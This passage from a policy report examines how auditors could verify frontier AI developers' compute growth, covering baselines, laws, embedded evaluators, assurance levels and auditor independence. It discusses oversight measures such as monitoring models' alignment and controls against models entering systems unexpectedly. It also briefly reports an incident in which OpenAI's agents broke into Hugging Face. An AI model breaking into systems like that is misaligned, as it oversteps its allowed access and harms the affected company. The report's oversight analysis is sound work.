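Rolling baselines do have advantages. The opening figure is never more than a year old, so most of the chips it counted are still there to inspect, and the auditor is less likely to have changed methods since. Rolling baselines also catch sudden jumps that a fixed baseline would allow. A developer that stayed at 100,000 H100e for two years could grow by about 120% in the third, to 219,700, and still meet the fixed limit.

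The Greenhouse Gas Protocol still allows rolling base years, but in a preliminary vote 41 of 47 members of its working group wanted to drop the option. For AI, it makes sense to use the fixed baseline as the main test and yearly growth as an additional one. The auditor can make a fresh count every few years and measure the next year's growth from it, as long as they still measure total growth from the original date. If the developer in the table grows by another 20% in the fourth year, it will have 3.46 times its original stock, however many times the auditor has recounted it.

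## Which of these checks can auditors carry out today?

As of December 2026, auditors need the developer's consent for most of the checks a baseline requires. The main American laws and promises cover safety practices, such as how a company assesses risks and reports incidents. They don't entitle an auditor to find out how many chips a company had on a given date. The EU comes closest to regulating disclosure of growth. It requires developers to document the computation used for each model they release there, but they give those documents to officials, not auditors.

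### The White House accord

The White House accord is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It has four layers, according to National Law Review. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports. The accord sets no penalties, doesn't define who counts as independent or what an auditor must test, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

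On 3 December the government and the companies set deadlines. CNA reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to announce, by the same day, a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

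None of these steps concerns growth. An auditor could confirm in January that a company's monitoring works without seeing a lease, a chip list or an inventory of datasets. The first layer could still help with a capability baseline, because a company that monitors capabilities during training will probably have test results for models it hasn't released.

The new auditors could also preserve evidence by asking on their first day for hashes of the company's chip list, dataset list and model files. A later auditor with more access could check these hashes against the originals. The accord doesn't include this step, but it would take the companies very little effort.

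### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so officials may learn something about unreleased models. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company has to know roughly how much compute its largest training runs use, but it doesn't have to publish the figure.

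Even for safety, the framework a developer publishes may not be the one its staff follow. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another "for real".

Two newer California laws deal with auditors. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both and asked a group of experts to advise him by November. The experts' questions include whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced developers and what counts as an adequate audit. Standards and a registry would help readers of an audit judge the auditor,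 but the auditor also needs a right to see the developer's records.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports, as SB 53 does. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits would make a baseline much easier to establish if they covered compute, but an audit of safety practices alone could leave compute out. In the meantime, developers can refuse to be audited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them for large developers.

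The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the computation and time they used for training, along with energy use and information about the data. The EU's AI Office can ask for these records and could use them to compare one developer's models over several years, but the size of a training run doesn't reliably show how many chips the developer has. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. A developer in that position could make its next run four times as large without buying more chips, by moving compute from experiments to the final run.

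Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, and securities law requires listed companies to have their annual accounts audited. Its financial auditor can therefore examine leases, invoices and payments, which are good evidence of rented compute. But the auditor's opinion covers only the accounts and doesn't verify the number of chips.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

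METR followed on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

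Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

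These terms are better than the ones METR had for its separate eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's growth, where Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. The table compares the accord and METR's new access with what a baseline audit needs.

| Need | White House accord | METR's access at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Site lists and chip records | No stated right | No stated right |
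| Contracts with cloud companies | No stated right | No stated right; privileged documents excluded |
| Workload logs | No stated right | Probably some, through internal tools |
| Data lists | No stated right | Probably some |
| Unreleased models | The company must monitor them | Yes, without some architecture details |
| Right to publish | None stated | Yes, with limited redactions |

Giving an auditor an employee's access may not be enough, because someone who works on alignment risk may never need to see a data-centre lease. A growth auditor also needs the access of a finance or infrastructure employee. Anthropic calls information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, so it may resist publication of the figures that matter most.

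thezvi welcomes the embedded evaluators but writes that the developers are not giving them the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to require embedded evaluators by law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out his five principles for a federal law, which also include mandatory audits by government agencies or licensed organisations. He discusses slowing development by limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or by banning models above a set capability level unless they have adequate safeguards. He prefers the ban, which would depend on reliable capability tests. A compute limit would need workload accounts.

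Embedded evaluators could already check two claims in that essay. Amodei says that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November until at least January. He also says that it won't use a new model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Workload logs would show when the large run began, and access logs would show who used a new model and for what. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so evaluators would also have to check that the company hadn't labelled part of the postponed work as smaller-scale research.

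OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan. OpenAI was still finalising contracts on 9 October, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It reached agreements with four evaluators in November, but these have not yet produced any reports.

OpenAI has also promised to regularly publish a measure of its models' perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. For a baseline, the auditor would have to use the same test text for every model and measure prediction error per character instead of per token.

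### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a software company.

The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that "talking to METR was my job." According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing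 any intellectual property.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says it uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers describe in their open letter, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources allege that the researchers shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

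Either way, the case could make staff more cautious with auditors. In the earlier example of 300 people who know about an omission, if fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report would fall from 95% to 45%. The developer and the auditor should therefore agree in writing, before interviews begin, on what staff may share and with whom. That would protect employees who follow the rules and make real leaks easier to identify.

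### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much they can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor may conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents, key staff | There were no glaring problems in one system | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
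| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More of the model's workings, samples of logs, compute allocation records, staff across the company | Practice matched policy in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, detailed logs and compute accounts, any process or decision | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring; collusion |
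| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, training data, short-notice inspections by independent teams | The company kept to a compute cap, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new evasion methods; compromised hardware supply |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, such as repeating some of the company's own tests, but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3 the auditor adds continuous monitoring, and at AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

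In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because it drew on internal data and staff interviews. But the levels describe confidence in safety claims, so an audit can reach AAL-2 without counting chips. A baseline audit needs a mix of checks from different levels. Counting racks during an announced visit requires no new technology, although Brundage and colleagues list physical inspections only at AAL-4. Ruling out unreported training runs is much harder and needs at least AAL-3. The audit report should therefore give separate ratings for whether the developer's reported figures are correct and whether they are complete.

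The cost of an audit is small for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Even $5 million a year would be about 0.02% of what Anthropic was spending on compute in mid-2026.

### Who should pay?

An auditor who depends on the developer for money or access has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to let them back in.

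Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a public letter in which more than 100 AI researchers set minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, including having no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition, because it also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict.

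METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it receives free use of their models. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares paid AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if they didn't like the rating. He expects that if AI developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers will do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

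Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it favours in the long run, would remove the direct payment. Random assignment would also stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve safety testing. Losing that competition matters less for a growth audit, because counting chips and matching invoices are fairly routine, so random assignment seems a good choice for those tasks.

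METR's record offers some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The next disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2, but it was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, that the company acknowledged the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

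METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider would have needed access to both versions of the report to find the difference. Evaluators that need the company's fees might be less willing to publish such a difference.

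### Are there enough auditors?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell may have a commercial interest in this view because his company sells security services, but the field is small. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

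Auditors also have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. If the first test is rushed, the baseline score could be too low.

The shortage is less serious for checking chips, because data-centre engineers and accountants can do much of that work. If a team can check 30 racks a day, the 295 checks in the earlier sampling example would take about ten days plus travel. Searching logs for unreported models needs people who understand AI training, and there are far fewer of them.

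### Trade secrets

Developers have an interest in keeping some of this evidence private. In a statement carried by Chan and Huamani, Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, calling the details commercially sensitive and arguing that helping rivals go faster would make the risks worse. But as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

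A growth audit could avoid part of this problem by publishing a growth ratio instead of the number of chips. The auditor would report, for example, that compute grew two- to threefold and that 10% of the opening stock was unconfirmed. A reader could still work out some totals from public figures. OpenAI has published a figure of 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, so two- to threefold growth in power would mean 3.8 to 5.7 gigawatts. That range is still wide enough to conceal most commercial details.

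Someone other than the auditor should see the full figures. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. For a growth audit, a second auditor could also read the complete file and say publicly whether they agree with the conclusion. Readers would then be relying on two organisations instead of one, and the figures could stay confidential.

### False reassurance

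A weak audit can be worse than none if people treat it as proof. In the first section's example, an audit that missed a fast-growing site reported 25% growth when the true figure was 71%. A regulator who read that audit might be less likely to look for the missing site.

Making audits compulsory may not help. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are just for show. They could both be right, depending on what the law requires. A duty to give the auditor every cloud contract, for example, is harder to evade than a duty to "have an audit".

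Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with an assurance level and to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. In a growth audit, auditors should also state what the headline figure covers, such as "25% at listed sites, with no search for others".

### What is possible in December 2026

The last column covers auditors hired to check growth, not financial auditors or government officials acting under their own powers.

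| Check | From public evidence | With voluntary access | Legal right for a growth auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate total compute | Yes, with a wide interval | Yes, more precisely | None needed for public evidence |
| Count chips at listed sites | No | Yes, if the cloud companies also agree | None |
| Confirm leases and deliveries | Partly, from company filings | Yes | None; financial auditors can see the contracts |
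| Check a released model's training compute | Sometimes | Yes | None; EU officials can request documents |
| Match GPU-hours to workload logs | No | Yes, but nobody has published such a check of a frontier developer | None |
| List all datasets | No, only broad summaries | Yes, for data the developer discloses | None |
| Test released models | Yes | Yes, with better elicitation | None needed for public access |
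| Test unreleased models | No | Yes, for models the developer discloses | None |
| Search for unreported sites | Partly, from permits and satellite images | Partly, from payments and interviews | None to enter sites or demand records |
| Publish without the developer's approval | Yes | Depends on the contract | No guaranteed right to publish confidential findings |
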